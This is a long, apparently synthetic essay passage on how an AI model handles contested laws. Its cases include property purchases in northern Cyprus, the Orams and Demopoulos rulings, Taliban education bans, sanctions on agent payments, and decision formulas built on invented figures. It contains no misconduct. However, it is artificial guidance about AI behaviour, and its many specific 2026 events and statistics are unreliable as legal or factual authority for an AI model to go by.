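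Another case may bring prosecutions closer to ordinary owners. T-VINE reported that a Turkish Cypriot diplomat had received a court summons over an exchange-title property that he bought in 2011 and sold to a German in 2023. But Πογιατζή (2026) wrote in *Σφετερισμός περιουσιών στα κατεχόμενα* that the police had only called him to give a statement and did not consider him an accused. An assistant that found only the first report would overstate how far the Republic has gone in prosecuting owners.

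The Republic can also seek arrests elsewhere in the European Union. On 1 July 2026 a court in Aix-en-Provence agreed to extradite a Lithuanian estate agent on a Cypriot warrant, a decision the Republic's Law Office called "exceptionally important", according to Cyprus Mail's *Extradition of Lithuanian for usurpation by French court ‘exceptionally important’* (2026). She replied that she ran a licensed company and followed northern law, T-VINE reported. She later failed to appear in court, and by September the police could not find her, according to Cyprus Mail's *Lithuanian wanted over property usurpation evades extradition* (2026).

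### The Orams judgment

A buyer who never faces a criminal charge could still lose money in a civil case. David and Linda Orams, a British couple, bought land in northern Cyprus in 2002 to build a holiday home. Meletis Apostolides, whose family had fled the area in 1974, sued them in Nicosia. The court ordered them to leave the land and pay him. No official in the north would carry out that order, so Apostolides asked the English courts to enforce it.

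The Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-420/07* (2009), a press release on the ruling, explains why he could. Cyprus had joined the EU in 2004 on terms that suspended EU law in the north. But his judgment came from a court in the government-controlled south, where EU law applied, and other member states had to enforce that court's judgments even though nobody could enforce them on the land itself. The English court had not identified any fundamental principle of British law that enforcement would breach, so the couple could not rely on the public policy exception.

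Apostolides could therefore pursue the couple's property in England, although the northern authorities still treated their purchase as valid. Britain has since left the EU, and the Orams ruling no longer obliges English courts to enforce new Cypriot judgments, but it remains a serious risk for a buyer with a flat in Spain or savings in Germany. The British guidance on this point still describes the United Kingdom as part of the EU, so an assistant can quote an official page accurately and still get the law wrong.

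### What Demopoulos decided

A seller in northern Cyprus may assure the buyer that a European court has approved the local property system. The seller probably means *Takis Demopoulos and Others v Turkey* (2010), in which the European Court of Human Rights rejected property claims by displaced Greek Cypriots because they had not first used the Immovable Property Commission. The northern authorities had set up this commission in 2005 to award compensation, exchange property or sometimes return it.

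The court found that the commission offered an accessible and effective remedy. Strasbourg Observers (2010) points out that it did so despite claims that the commission lacked impartiality because the northern president appoints its members. The Cyprus government's *The Cyprus Question* stresses that the court treated the commission as a remedy provided by Turkey, not by the northern regime.

By 17 July 2026 the commission had received 8,715 applications and examined 3,288, according to Politis' *Compensation Awards Reach €776m for Greek Cypriot Property Owners* (2026). It had awarded about £663 million, returned property in only seven cases, and combined a return with compensation in eight more. Cyprus Mail's *Greek Cypriot refugees increasingly turn to IPC for compensation* (2026) reports another 40 applications by mid-August. Under northern law, owners who accept compensation give up their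 claim to the land. A buyer therefore has reason to ask whether the commission has settled the claim to a particular plot. Even if it has, the Republic's register may still name the old owner.

Lawyers disagree about how much protection *Demopoulos* gives buyers. In *Expert Opinion*, written for Aykut's defence, Benvenisti (2024) argued that deals made since the 2005 law are valid under international law and the European Convention on Human Rights. He distinguished Turkey's duty to make up for the original seizures from the rights of individuals who later bought the land in good faith. In his view, people can gain rights by reasonably relying on the situation a wrong has produced, even though the wrong itself creates none. He also invoked the Namibia exception and pointed out that the current residents have human rights too, which courts must weigh against those of the former owners.

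This is a serious argument from a leading scholar of occupation law, but in *Demopoulos* the court decided only where former owners had to take their claims first. It did not decide whether a particular buyer owned a particular house, or whether Cyprus could prosecute. In a 2014 ruling between Cyprus and Turkey, the same court said that Turkey could not comply with its obligations while being complicit in the unlawful sale of Greek Cypriot homes. The Namibia exception is also easier to apply to a birth certificate than to a holiday home, because accepting the certificate takes nothing from anyone else. Aykut pleaded guilty ten months after Benvenisti wrote the opinion, so a buyer should not treat the argument as a defence that has succeeded.

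### A model answer

In a contested case, a good answer names the authority whose rule it states and explains the practical effect of that rule. It then covers any other authority that could treat the user differently, including where that authority can act. It also needs a date and a useful next step. A buyer who asks "Can I buy a house in northern Cyprus as a foreigner?" might get this reply:

> As of December 2026, the authorities in northern Cyprus let foreigners buy a house if they get a permit. But the Republic of Cyprus, which almost every government recognises, still treats Greek Cypriots who owned land there before 1974 as its owners. Buying their land without their consent can be a crime, with up to seven years in prison, and other EU countries may arrest you on a Cypriot warrant. The owner could also sue you and claim against your property in the EU. Land that Turkish Cypriots owned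 before 1974 carries less risk. I recommend having an independent lawyer check who owned the plot in 1974 before you sign or pay anything. Do you know what kind of title it has?

Each sentence has a purpose:

- **The permit and the warning:** The reply starts with the northern rule because the user asked about buying there. It attributes the rule to "the authorities in northern Cyprus", which keeps the statement detached. The warning is in the same sentence so that a user who stops reading early still sees it.
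- **The Republic's view of ownership:** Without this, the threat of arrest would make no sense. The sentence mentions recognition because it explains why other countries cooperate with the Republic, and it leaves open which side is right.
- **The criminal risk:** "Can be a crime" is more accurate than "is a crime", since article 303A requires intent to defraud. "May arrest you" reflects the French case without suggesting that every buyer is on a wanted list.
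- **The civil risk:** This is the practical effect of the Orams judgment. The reply doesn't name the case, because the user needs to know which property is at risk more than who the parties were.
- **Turkish Cypriot land:** The first four sentences could suggest that every purchase is equally dangerous, which would be wrong. "Less risk" is deliberately modest, because the user could still be refused a permit.
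- **The lawyer:** The British guidance reports that some lawyers also act for the seller or builder, so the reply specifies an independent one. It comes before signing or paying because those steps are the hardest to undo.
- **The question about title:** The user's answer would tell the assistant which risks to explain next.

The reply omits the compensation commission, the limit on how many houses a foreigner may own and the chance that a peace settlement would return the property to its former owner. The assistant can add these if the conversation continues. It should also change the emphasis for different users. A Turkish citizen who lives in Kyrenia and never visits the EU has a much lower risk of arrest than a German, but the assistant should still mention the risk in case that person later decides to travel there.

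### When to ask first

The buyer's request names a place, so the assistant can give a useful answer before asking anything. Other requests leave more open. A simple rule is to ask first if

*p × L > c*

where *p* is the chance of assuming the wrong law, *L* is the loss that this would cause, and *c* is the cost of asking, including the user's time and irritation. The figures below are invented to show how the rule works.

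| Request | Chance of wrong law (*p*) | Loss (*L*) | *p × L* | Cost of asking (*c*) | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the public holidays in Nicosia for a quiz | 30% | £1 | £0.30 | £0.50 | No |
| Explain how to buy "a house in Cyprus" for £150,000 | 10% | £150,000 | £15,000 | £0.50 | Yes |

Nicosia is divided, and each side has its own holidays. The assistant could list the Republic's holidays, label them as such and mention that the north's differ. For the house, even a tiny chance of error justifies a question, because the rule would recommend asking whenever the chance of assuming the wrong law exceeded *c ÷ L*, which is 1 in 300,000 here.

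The assistant has to estimate *p* and may well estimate it too low, since models often default to one country's law without evidence about the user. The rule also assumes that the user's reply will resolve the uncertainty. If the reply has only a chance *q* of doing so, the expected benefit of asking falls to *q × p × L*. For the couple from Hargeisa, asking which office will receive their certificate is much more useful than asking which country they married in.

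The assistant can sometimes cover both laws instead of asking a clarifying question, if there are only two and both answers are short. When it does need to ask, it should give any urgent warning first, because some users never reply. If someone writes that they are about to pay a deposit on a house "in Cyprus", the assistant can tell them to wait and then ask which side of the island the house is on.

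### When answering the question is dangerous

When an assistant asks some users a question, the main risk is that someone else may read their reply. Russian officials have searched phones at checkpoints in occupied parts of Ukraine. A parent in Sevastopol who asks how to register a newborn could be in danger if the conversation contains the sentence "I consider myself Ukrainian". If the assistant asked about allegiance, the parent would have to write that, lie, or give up on getting an answer.

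The same formula can account for this danger if *c* includes it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the assistant will assume the wrong law, which would lose the user £500 in fees and travel. The expected loss is £100. If there is also a 1 in 500 chance that a hostile official reads the reply, causing harm equivalent to £100,000, the expected cost of asking is £200, so the assistant should not ask. Nobody can accurately value detention in pounds, but even a rough estimate shows why a question that is safe to ask a user in Leeds may be too dangerous to ask one in Sevastopol.

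The assistant can instead explain both procedures. It can start with what the local registry issues. It can then explain that Ukraine does not accept those certificates as they stand, but that Ukrainian courts can confirm a birth in occupied territory, and officials can then issue a Ukrainian certificate. The parent can choose without telling the assistant anything. This answer will be longer, and a frightened reader may find it harder to follow, so the assistant should put each procedure under a plain heading.

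If the assistant needs more information, it should ask about the task rather than the person. Answering "Where will you need to use the certificate?" reveals less about the user than answering "Which government do you support?", and the assistant can say that answering is optional. It should not repeat a location picked up from the device or save an inferred nationality for later conversations.

Less extreme cases call for similar care. The British guidance warns that when someone crosses the Green Line, the boundary between the two parts of Cyprus, Cypriot officials may confiscate documents about a property purchase and ask for a statement. An assistant can explain this law without asking whether the user has already bought a house. It can say that anyone who has should speak to a criminal lawyer before crossing.

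None of these precautions makes a conversation private. The assistant usually doesn't know who else can open the account or what the company keeps, so it should never assure a user that nobody will see what they write.

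## When should a contested law change what an assistant agrees to do?

An assistant can tell a house buyer what the northern Cypriot authorities allow and what the Republic of Cyprus punishes, then leave the decision to the buyer. But it must decide for itself when someone asks for help that one authority forbids, or that only a disputed authority permits. A woman in Kabul may want to learn chemistry although the Taliban have closed the universities to women. A man in Perth may ask how to make a drug that he says his private republic has legalised. Someone else may tell an AI agent, a model that can act through other software, to pay a fee to a government that most countries don't recognise.

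### Two reasons to take notice of a law

A developer may want its models to follow a law simply to protect the company, which is one of OpenAI's goals for its Model Spec. On this view, a law matters only as far as the authority behind it can fine the company, block its service or arrest its staff, regardless of how that authority came to power.

A law can also be evidence. A ban on a pesticide suggests someone found it dangerous. A law that closes shops on Sundays may reflect a decision people made through a process they could influence, which gives outsiders some reason to respect it even if they would have decided differently. Anthropic's constitution treats the rule of law as one value among many, which is closer to this view.

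For most laws in most countries, both views lead to the same behaviour. They can lead to different behaviour when an authority has power or legitimacy but not both.

| Law | Could the authority penalise the developer? | Is the law evidence of harm or of a fair decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's privacy rules | Yes | Yes |
| A military government's order to leave an election result out of answers | Yes, if the company operates there | No |
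| A tribe's rule against outsiders recording a ceremony | Hardly | Yes |
| The Taliban's ban on women at university | Only if the company has staff or sales there | No |

An assistant that treated law purely as a constraint on its developer would hide the election result and help a visitor smuggle a microphone into the ceremony. If it treated law as evidence, it would share the result and refuse to help with the microphone. The developer may still have to obey the military government or leave the country, but it normally makes that choice before any conversation starts. For the requests that remain, the assistant needs to treat law as evidence.

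An assistant should judge each law separately, because a government's legitimacy is a poor guide to its individual rules. A speed limit set by the Taliban still protects pedestrians in Kabul, and an elected parliament can pass a cruel law. Courts also judge the particular law when they use the public policy exception.

### Mr Oppenheimer's pension

The leading English discussion is in a House of Lords tax case, *Oppenheimer v. Cattermole* (1975). Meier Oppenheimer had taught at a Jewish orphanage in Bavaria. He escaped to Britain in 1939, after a short time in a concentration camp, and became British in 1948. Germany later paid him a pension. Under the two countries' tax treaties, Britain could not tax the pension if he was still German as well as British.

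In November 1941 the Nazi government had issued a decree that took German nationality from Jews living abroad and confiscated their property. If an English court treated the decree as law, Oppenheimer was no longer a German national and owed the tax.

Oppenheimer lost because he had applied for German nationality too late for the tax years in dispute, not because of the decree. Germany's highest constitutional court had held in 1968 that the decree was void from the start. But the country's 1949 constitution treated the decree's victims as German only if they returned or applied, so as not to force the nationality on anyone.

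The judges still discussed what they would have done if the decree had been the only relevant German law, though these remarks don't bind later courts. Lord Cross would have refused to treat the decree as law at all, because it singled out people by race, took all their property that the state could reach and removed their citizenship. He called this "so grave an infringement of human rights" that English courts should not recognise it. Two other judges agreed with his approach.

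Lord Pearson disagreed. The Nazi government had held full power for years and Britain had recognised it, so he thought it had changed Oppenheimer's status, however wickedly, and that only a later German government could put this right. He also warned that pretending the decree had never taken effect might not be kind to someone who was content not to be German. Lord Hailsham left the question open but saw little value in "adding hardship to injustice" to make a point about the decree's cruelty.

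The worry about hardship was realistic. Lord Cross accepted that many of the decree's victims, if not most, would not have wanted to remain German. For that reason, courts in several countries had given effect to the decree even though they called it barbarous. But Lord Cross thought that whether a decree counts as law could not depend on who would benefit in a particular case.

A court needs a rule it can apply to everyone, but an assistant often doesn't have to choose one. For example, it can ignore an oppressive edict when deciding whether to teach someone, then describe the same edict as in force when that person applies for asylum.

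### A stolen airline

In 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, declared it Iraqi territory and flew ten of Kuwait Airways' aircraft to Iraq. Quimbee's *Kuwait Airways Corp. v. Iraqi Airways Co* describes how Iraq then dissolved the airline by decree and gave all its assets to the state-owned Iraqi Airways. Kuwait Airways sued in England. The decree was central to the defence because, if it was valid, Iraqi Airways had only kept its own aircraft.

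In 2002 the House of Lords refused to recognise the decree. According to a summary by Blackstone Chambers, a group of London barristers, recognition would have been manifestly contrary to English public policy and to Britain's obligations under the UN Charter. The Security Council had condemned the invasion, so the judges did not have to rely on their own opinion of it. *Public policy und die Wirkungen des Völkerrechts im englischen internationalen Privatrecht* reproduces the case's official summary, which says English courts may take account of international law where the standard they apply is "clear and manageable". Lord Scott dissented.

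In both cases, everyone accepted that the decree came from the government of a recognised state, and the judges objected to what the decree did. In the Hargeisa marriage case, the government was unrecognised but its marriage law was unobjectionable. So neither a court nor an assistant can determine whether a law is tolerable from whether the government behind it is recognised.

### Why courts rarely refuse

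Lord Cross wrote that a judge should be "very slow to refuse" effect to a foreign state's legislation on matters within that state's authority, because the judge may not properly understand why the state passed the law and a refusal may embarrass the judge's own government.

Confidence that a law is immoral also tends to look misplaced later. In *Luther v Sagor*, the case about goods the Soviets had nationalised, one judge remarked that people who might pay more than half their income in tax could hardly call a foreign state immoral for taking private property. In 1918, Judge Cardozo of New York similarly wrote that another American state's law is not wrong just because New York deals with the same problem differently.

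Lord Cross's first reason applies even more to an assistant than to a judge, because models are unreliable on poorly documented legal systems and no expert witness corrects their mistakes. His diplomatic reason is weaker for an assistant, although an offended government might block the service.

But an assistant's help often does much less than a court's refusal to apply a law. The House of Lords' ruling decided who owned the aircraft. An assistant that explains a chemical reaction to a student in Kabul doesn't change anyone's legal position, so it doesn't need to decide whether the Taliban's edict is law. The courts' high threshold makes sense for an assistant when its help would override a law and leave someone else worse off, but it is higher than ordinary help requires.

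### Studying in Afghanistan

Suppose a woman in Kabul who had to abandon a pharmacy degree asks for help with organic chemistry. The assistant should first check what the ban on women's education covers, because it is narrower than many people assume.

Girls' secondary schools in Afghanistan reopened on 23 March 2022, but the Taliban's leader closed them again within hours. Women have been unable to attend university since 20 December 2022. UNAMA, the UN mission in Afghanistan, reports in its *Update on the human rights situation in Afghanistan* (2026) that 120,000 men and no women took part in this year's public university entrance exams. KabulNow's *Taliban Bans Girls from Private Education Centers in Western Afghanistan* (2024) describes a letter that extended the ban on older girls to private centres in Herat. The authorities barred women from medical training the same month.

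ABC News' *Some Afghan women quietly defy Taliban bans* (November 2026) reports that women may still take language courses and study Islam. More importantly for this request, Reid's *Beyond the Ban* (August 2026), a study based on 28 interviews, found that the state had not so far banned online learning. An assistant that refused because "studying is illegal for you" would be enforcing a rule that the Taliban don't appear to have made.

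That could change quickly. The Taliban's leader shut down the internet for several days in September 2025 and banned officials from using smartphones in June 2026. Reid quotes a young woman who runs a mentoring scheme for Afghan girls and thinks the Taliban might "wake up one morning angry" and close something else.

Some students already use AI. One girl told Reid that her secret school has a single teacher for five subjects, so the class turns to Google and ChatGPT when the teacher is weak in one of them. She found these less useful than a teacher who could explain a concept clearly. *La red secreta para educar niñas en Afganistán* (Baena, 2026) also mentions AI as a way to learn mathematics in clandestine classes.

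Under the edicts, Afghan officials can punish the woman and anyone in the country who teaches her in person. But the assistant's developer probably has no operations there, and chemistry lessons harm nobody, so the assistant should teach her as it would teach a student in Lisbon. She doesn't need a warning about the ban, which she knows far better than the assistant does. Short text answers would suit a slow connection. Because a chatbot can't award a qualification, it could also mention online schools that offer Afghan girls recognised diplomas.

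If she then says she wants to teach six neighbours in her living room, the assistant should discuss the danger. *Access to education*, from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), reports that officials in some areas have tolerated informal schooling, but that the Taliban have also been finding and closing secret classes. Reid describes two cases in which parents apparently reported a school. In one, officials jailed and tortured the school's head. In the other, a father was angry that his daughter had refused an early marriage to keep studying.

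The assistant can't tell her how likely arrest is. UNAMA documented at least 389 arbitrary arrests and detentions by the morality police from April to June 2026, but these mostly concerned women's dress, men's beards and haircuts, and music. Outlook India's *What Did UNAMA’s Afghanistan Rights Report Find* (2026) reports 443 such arrests and detentions for the following three months. Neither number measures the risk of holding a home class. The assistant can describe how officials have discovered other classes, help her plan the lessons and leave the decision to her.

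There is a strong case that the ban on women's education would meet even the courts' high threshold, because it excludes people from education on the basis of their sex. In October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council unanimously urged the Taliban to repeal all practices that restrict women's and girls' fundamental freedoms, according to Al-Monitor's *UN rights council slams Taliban's 'oppression' of women* (2026). EUAA's *General situation under Taliban rule* records that in July 2025 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for the Taliban's leader and chief justice on charges of persecution.

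The Taliban reply that they protect women's rights within Sharia and Afghan custom. An outsider should take the appeal to Sharia and custom seriously, because an assistant could easily mistake its developer's customs for universal ones. But women had no say in the edicts, and the Taliban themselves argued over whether to reopen the schools. A psychologist who works with secret schools told Reid that more families want places than her organisation can afford. She is not neutral, but her account doesn't suggest that the community chose the ban.

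A request about a law that the woman cannot avoid would be harder. In May 2026 the Taliban published a code on how wives may seek separation. According to UNAMA, the husband must normally consent, and the wife of a missing man must wait until his whole generation has died. If she asks how to leave her husband, the assistant should explain this code accurately and help her find any ground it allows, because an Afghan court will apply it. If the assistant treated the code as void, as Lord Cross would have treated the Nazi decree, she would be left with a petition that no judge in Kabul would accept.

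### A permission from a private republic

The man in Perth wants a recipe for methamphetamine. He says that his republic has its own constitution, that its parliament has legalised the drug, and that the assistant must respect local law.

Australian law matters to him because Australian police can arrest him whatever his republic's parliament decided. The assistant can refuse without discussing sovereignty, because making the drug at home risks fire and poisoning, and the product harms people who had no part in the vote. These dangers would remain even if Japan legalised the drug. The assistant should briefly explain them, mention that Australian law still applies to him, and offer health information if he uses the drug.

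Local law should make a difference when a trader in Hargeisa, Somaliland, asks for a business plan for importing khat, a mild stimulant leaf that people chew. Britain banned khat in 2014, but Somaliland allows and taxes it, which shows that the trade is a normal business where the user lives. Somaliland's lack of recognition doesn't matter, because the assistant would presumably help a trader in Ethiopia, where khat is also legal. The assistant should still warn the trader against sending any to Britain.

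The assistant can ask what it would do if a state that everyone recognises had passed the contested law. If it would still refuse the request, the law's permission can't change the answer. If it would agree, the lack of recognition is not a good reason to refuse, provided that some real authority applies the law where the user is. This test doesn't work for a law that exists only in the user's message, because anyone can invent one.

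### An agent with a fee to pay

An agent can act for the user, for example by submitting a form or transferring money. If the recipient is an unrecognised authority, sanctions may make this illegal. Governments use sanctions to forbid people and companies under their jurisdiction to deal with certain people, organisations or territories.

Sanctions don't closely track whether a government is recognised. Somaliland has faced no general ban on dealing with its authorities, while a recognised government such as Russia's has faced extensive sanctions. An agent therefore can't infer from an authority's lack of recognition that a payment is forbidden, or from a country's seat at the United Nations that it is allowed.

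The assistant also has to ask whom the sanctions bind. American sanctions generally bind American citizens and companies wherever they are, as well as anyone in the United States. A Kenyan user may be free to make a payment that the American company running the assistant is barred from processing, and a third country's rules may bind the user's bank. American and British authorities can impose civil fines on people who did not know they were breaking sanctions, so good faith isn't a full defence.

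| Task | Sanctions to check | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a court in Hargeisa for a copy of a marriage certificate | No general ban on Somaliland's authorities; the receiving bank or a named person could still be on a list | Check the recipient, show the user the details and pay after confirmation |
| Pay a passport fee to an office in Kabul | The United States lists the Taliban as a terrorist group, but a Treasury licence of February 2022 permits taxes, fees and permits | Confirm that the licence is still in force and covers the payment, then ask the user to approve it |
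| Pay to register the purchase of a flat in Sevastopol | Since 2014 the United States has banned most American services to Crimea, and the EU has banned purchases of property there | Stop before paying, explain the restrictions and suggest a sanctions lawyer |

Sanctions rules need checking on the day of the payment. Governments often add and remove names and can withdraw a licence at short notice, and the EU's Crimea measures lapse unless its members renew them each year. A model's memory isn't reliable enough for this, even if it is enough to explain what sanctions are.

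The protective view of law is useful here. Paying a £20 passport fee may do no harm, and the user may badly need the passport, but the agent still can't make a payment that its operator may not lawfully process. It can say so and explain how the user might pay directly if the user's own law allows that. It should not route the money through a friend's account in Dubai to hide where it is going, because that would evade a law that applies.

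Filing papers can be riskier than paying. A passport application may give the authorities in Kabul the current address of someone who fled from them, and that disclosure can't be undone. A permit application in northern Cyprus may become evidence if the Republic of Cyprus prosecutes the purchase. Before submitting anything, the agent should tell the user which office will receive the information and suggest leaving out whatever the form doesn't require.

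### How sure the assistant needs to be

Agents need more certainty for these steps than an assistant needs for an answer. Suppose that acting on an assumption brings a benefit *B* if the assumption is right and a loss *L* if it is wrong, and that it is right with probability *p*. Acting is worthwhile only if

*p × B > (1 − p) × L*

which is the same as

*p > L ÷ (B + L)*

The figures in this table are invented.

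| Step | Benefit (*B*) | Loss if wrong (*L*) | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain which office charges the fee | £50 | £10 | 17% |
| Pay through a service that refunds most mistakes | £50 | £500 | 91% |
| Pay by a transfer that nobody can reverse | £50 | £5,000 | 99% |

The explanation needs less certainty because the user can check it before anything happens. An assistant should still aim far higher than 17%, and it can include its doubts in the explanation but not in a bank transfer. The refund reduces the loss from an ordinary mistake, such as paying the wrong office, but it doesn't help much with sanctions because the payment may already have broken the law.

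When an authority is contested, the agent may never reach 99% certainty by searching. It can still do the reversible work, such as completing the form, calculating the fee and finding the official address, and let the user take the last step. If the user has never heard of the sanctions, their approval adds no certainty, so the agent has to explain what could go wrong before asking for it.

Some answers, like some actions, can't be undone. Nobody can take back a drug recipe, and a house buyer who reads "yes, you can buy" may sign a contract within the hour. How certain an assistant needs to be about which law applies should depend on what will probably follow, so in most conversations it needs less certainty to explain than to act.

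### Should permissions and prohibitions count differently?

The assistant agrees to teach in the Kabul request despite the Taliban's prohibition, but it gives no weight to the private republic's permission in the Perth request. More generally, an assistant should rarely give harmful help because a claimed law permits it, and it should not refuse harmless help solely because an oppressive law forbids it.

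The main argument for treating contested permissions differently from contested bans is that wrongly accepting a permission can do more harm. Other people may suffer if the assistant wrongly accepts a permission to make a dangerous drug, whereas wrongly ignoring a ban on chemistry lessons only lets someone learn chemistry. Users also have an incentive to invent permissions, but hardly anyone has a reason to invent a ban on a harmless subject.

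One objection is that the asymmetry favours the developer's own society. An American company may regard alcohol as ordinary and khat as a drug, so its assistant may refuse to help a khat trader in Somaliland but help a distiller in Scotland. Asking what the assistant would do if a recognised state had the same law removes only part of this bias, because the assistant still uses the developer's idea of harm to decide which permissions to doubt. When a moderate risk falls mainly on consenting adults, the assistant should therefore give real weight to local permission, including permission under the law of an unrecognised state or an Indigenous people.

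Oppressive laws are also harder to identify than the Afghan example suggests. The mother in Germany who wants to teach her children at home may feel as strongly about compulsory schooling as the student in Kabul feels about her exclusion. The assistant can give her children the same chemistry lesson, since German law doesn't forbid learning at home after school. But it shouldn't help her deceive the education office. Germany's parliaments can change the rule, parents can challenge it in independent courts, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted it in 2006. The children also have an interest in attending school that may differ from their mother's.

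Legitimacy therefore matters more the more an assistant is helping someone evade enforcement rather than helping with the lesson itself. An assistant can reasonably suggest that the Afghan student keep her textbooks on her phone, as one teacher Reid interviewed does in case officials stop her. It would be wrong to give similar advice on hiding children from German inspectors.

Ignoring an oppressive law is most dangerous for the user. A lesson that harms nobody could still get her beaten if someone hostile finds it. But refusing would take the decision away from her, and she can judge the danger where she lives better than a model can. The assistant should help as inconspicuously as it can and mention risks she may not know about.

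### Is the developer now judging governments?

A critic could say that this makes an American company the judge of other people's governments. Nobody in Afghanistan elected OpenAI or Anthropic. Lord Cross had five days of fresh evidence on German law, arguments from both sides and four colleagues who could disagree with him in public. A user who gets a refusal gets none of this process, and the government whose law the assistant ignored has no chance to reply. In *Luther v Sagor*, the judge who declined to call Soviet law immoral thought such accusations should be left to ministers because they could lead to war.

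Refusing the student in Kabul because of the edict would also be a judgement about whose law deserves obedience, and a worse one than helping. The assistant would be extending the Taliban's ban to servers in another country, which the Taliban could not have done themselves.

The assistant can also keep its judgement narrow. It can teach chemistry without deciding whether the Taliban are a legitimate government, just as the English judges didn't have to decide who should govern Iraq. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. Under that approach, a model that teaches chemistry is answering a harmless question and has no mission to undermine governments it dislikes.

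When the assistant needs a stronger judgement, for example before helping someone hide from officials, it can look for findings made outside the company. For Afghanistan, the unanimous Human Rights Council resolution and the arrest warrants serve much the same purpose as the Security Council resolutions did in the Kuwait Airways case. They make the standard clearer and leave less to the developer's preferences.

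International bodies condemn isolated governments more readily than powerful ones, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any resolution against itself. An assistant that waited for international condemnation before disregarding a law would therefore disregard Afghan laws more readily than Chinese or American laws that did the same thing. It doesn't need to wait when the help is harmless, such as teaching a student a subject their government has banned, whether the student is in Kabul or in a country with a veto.
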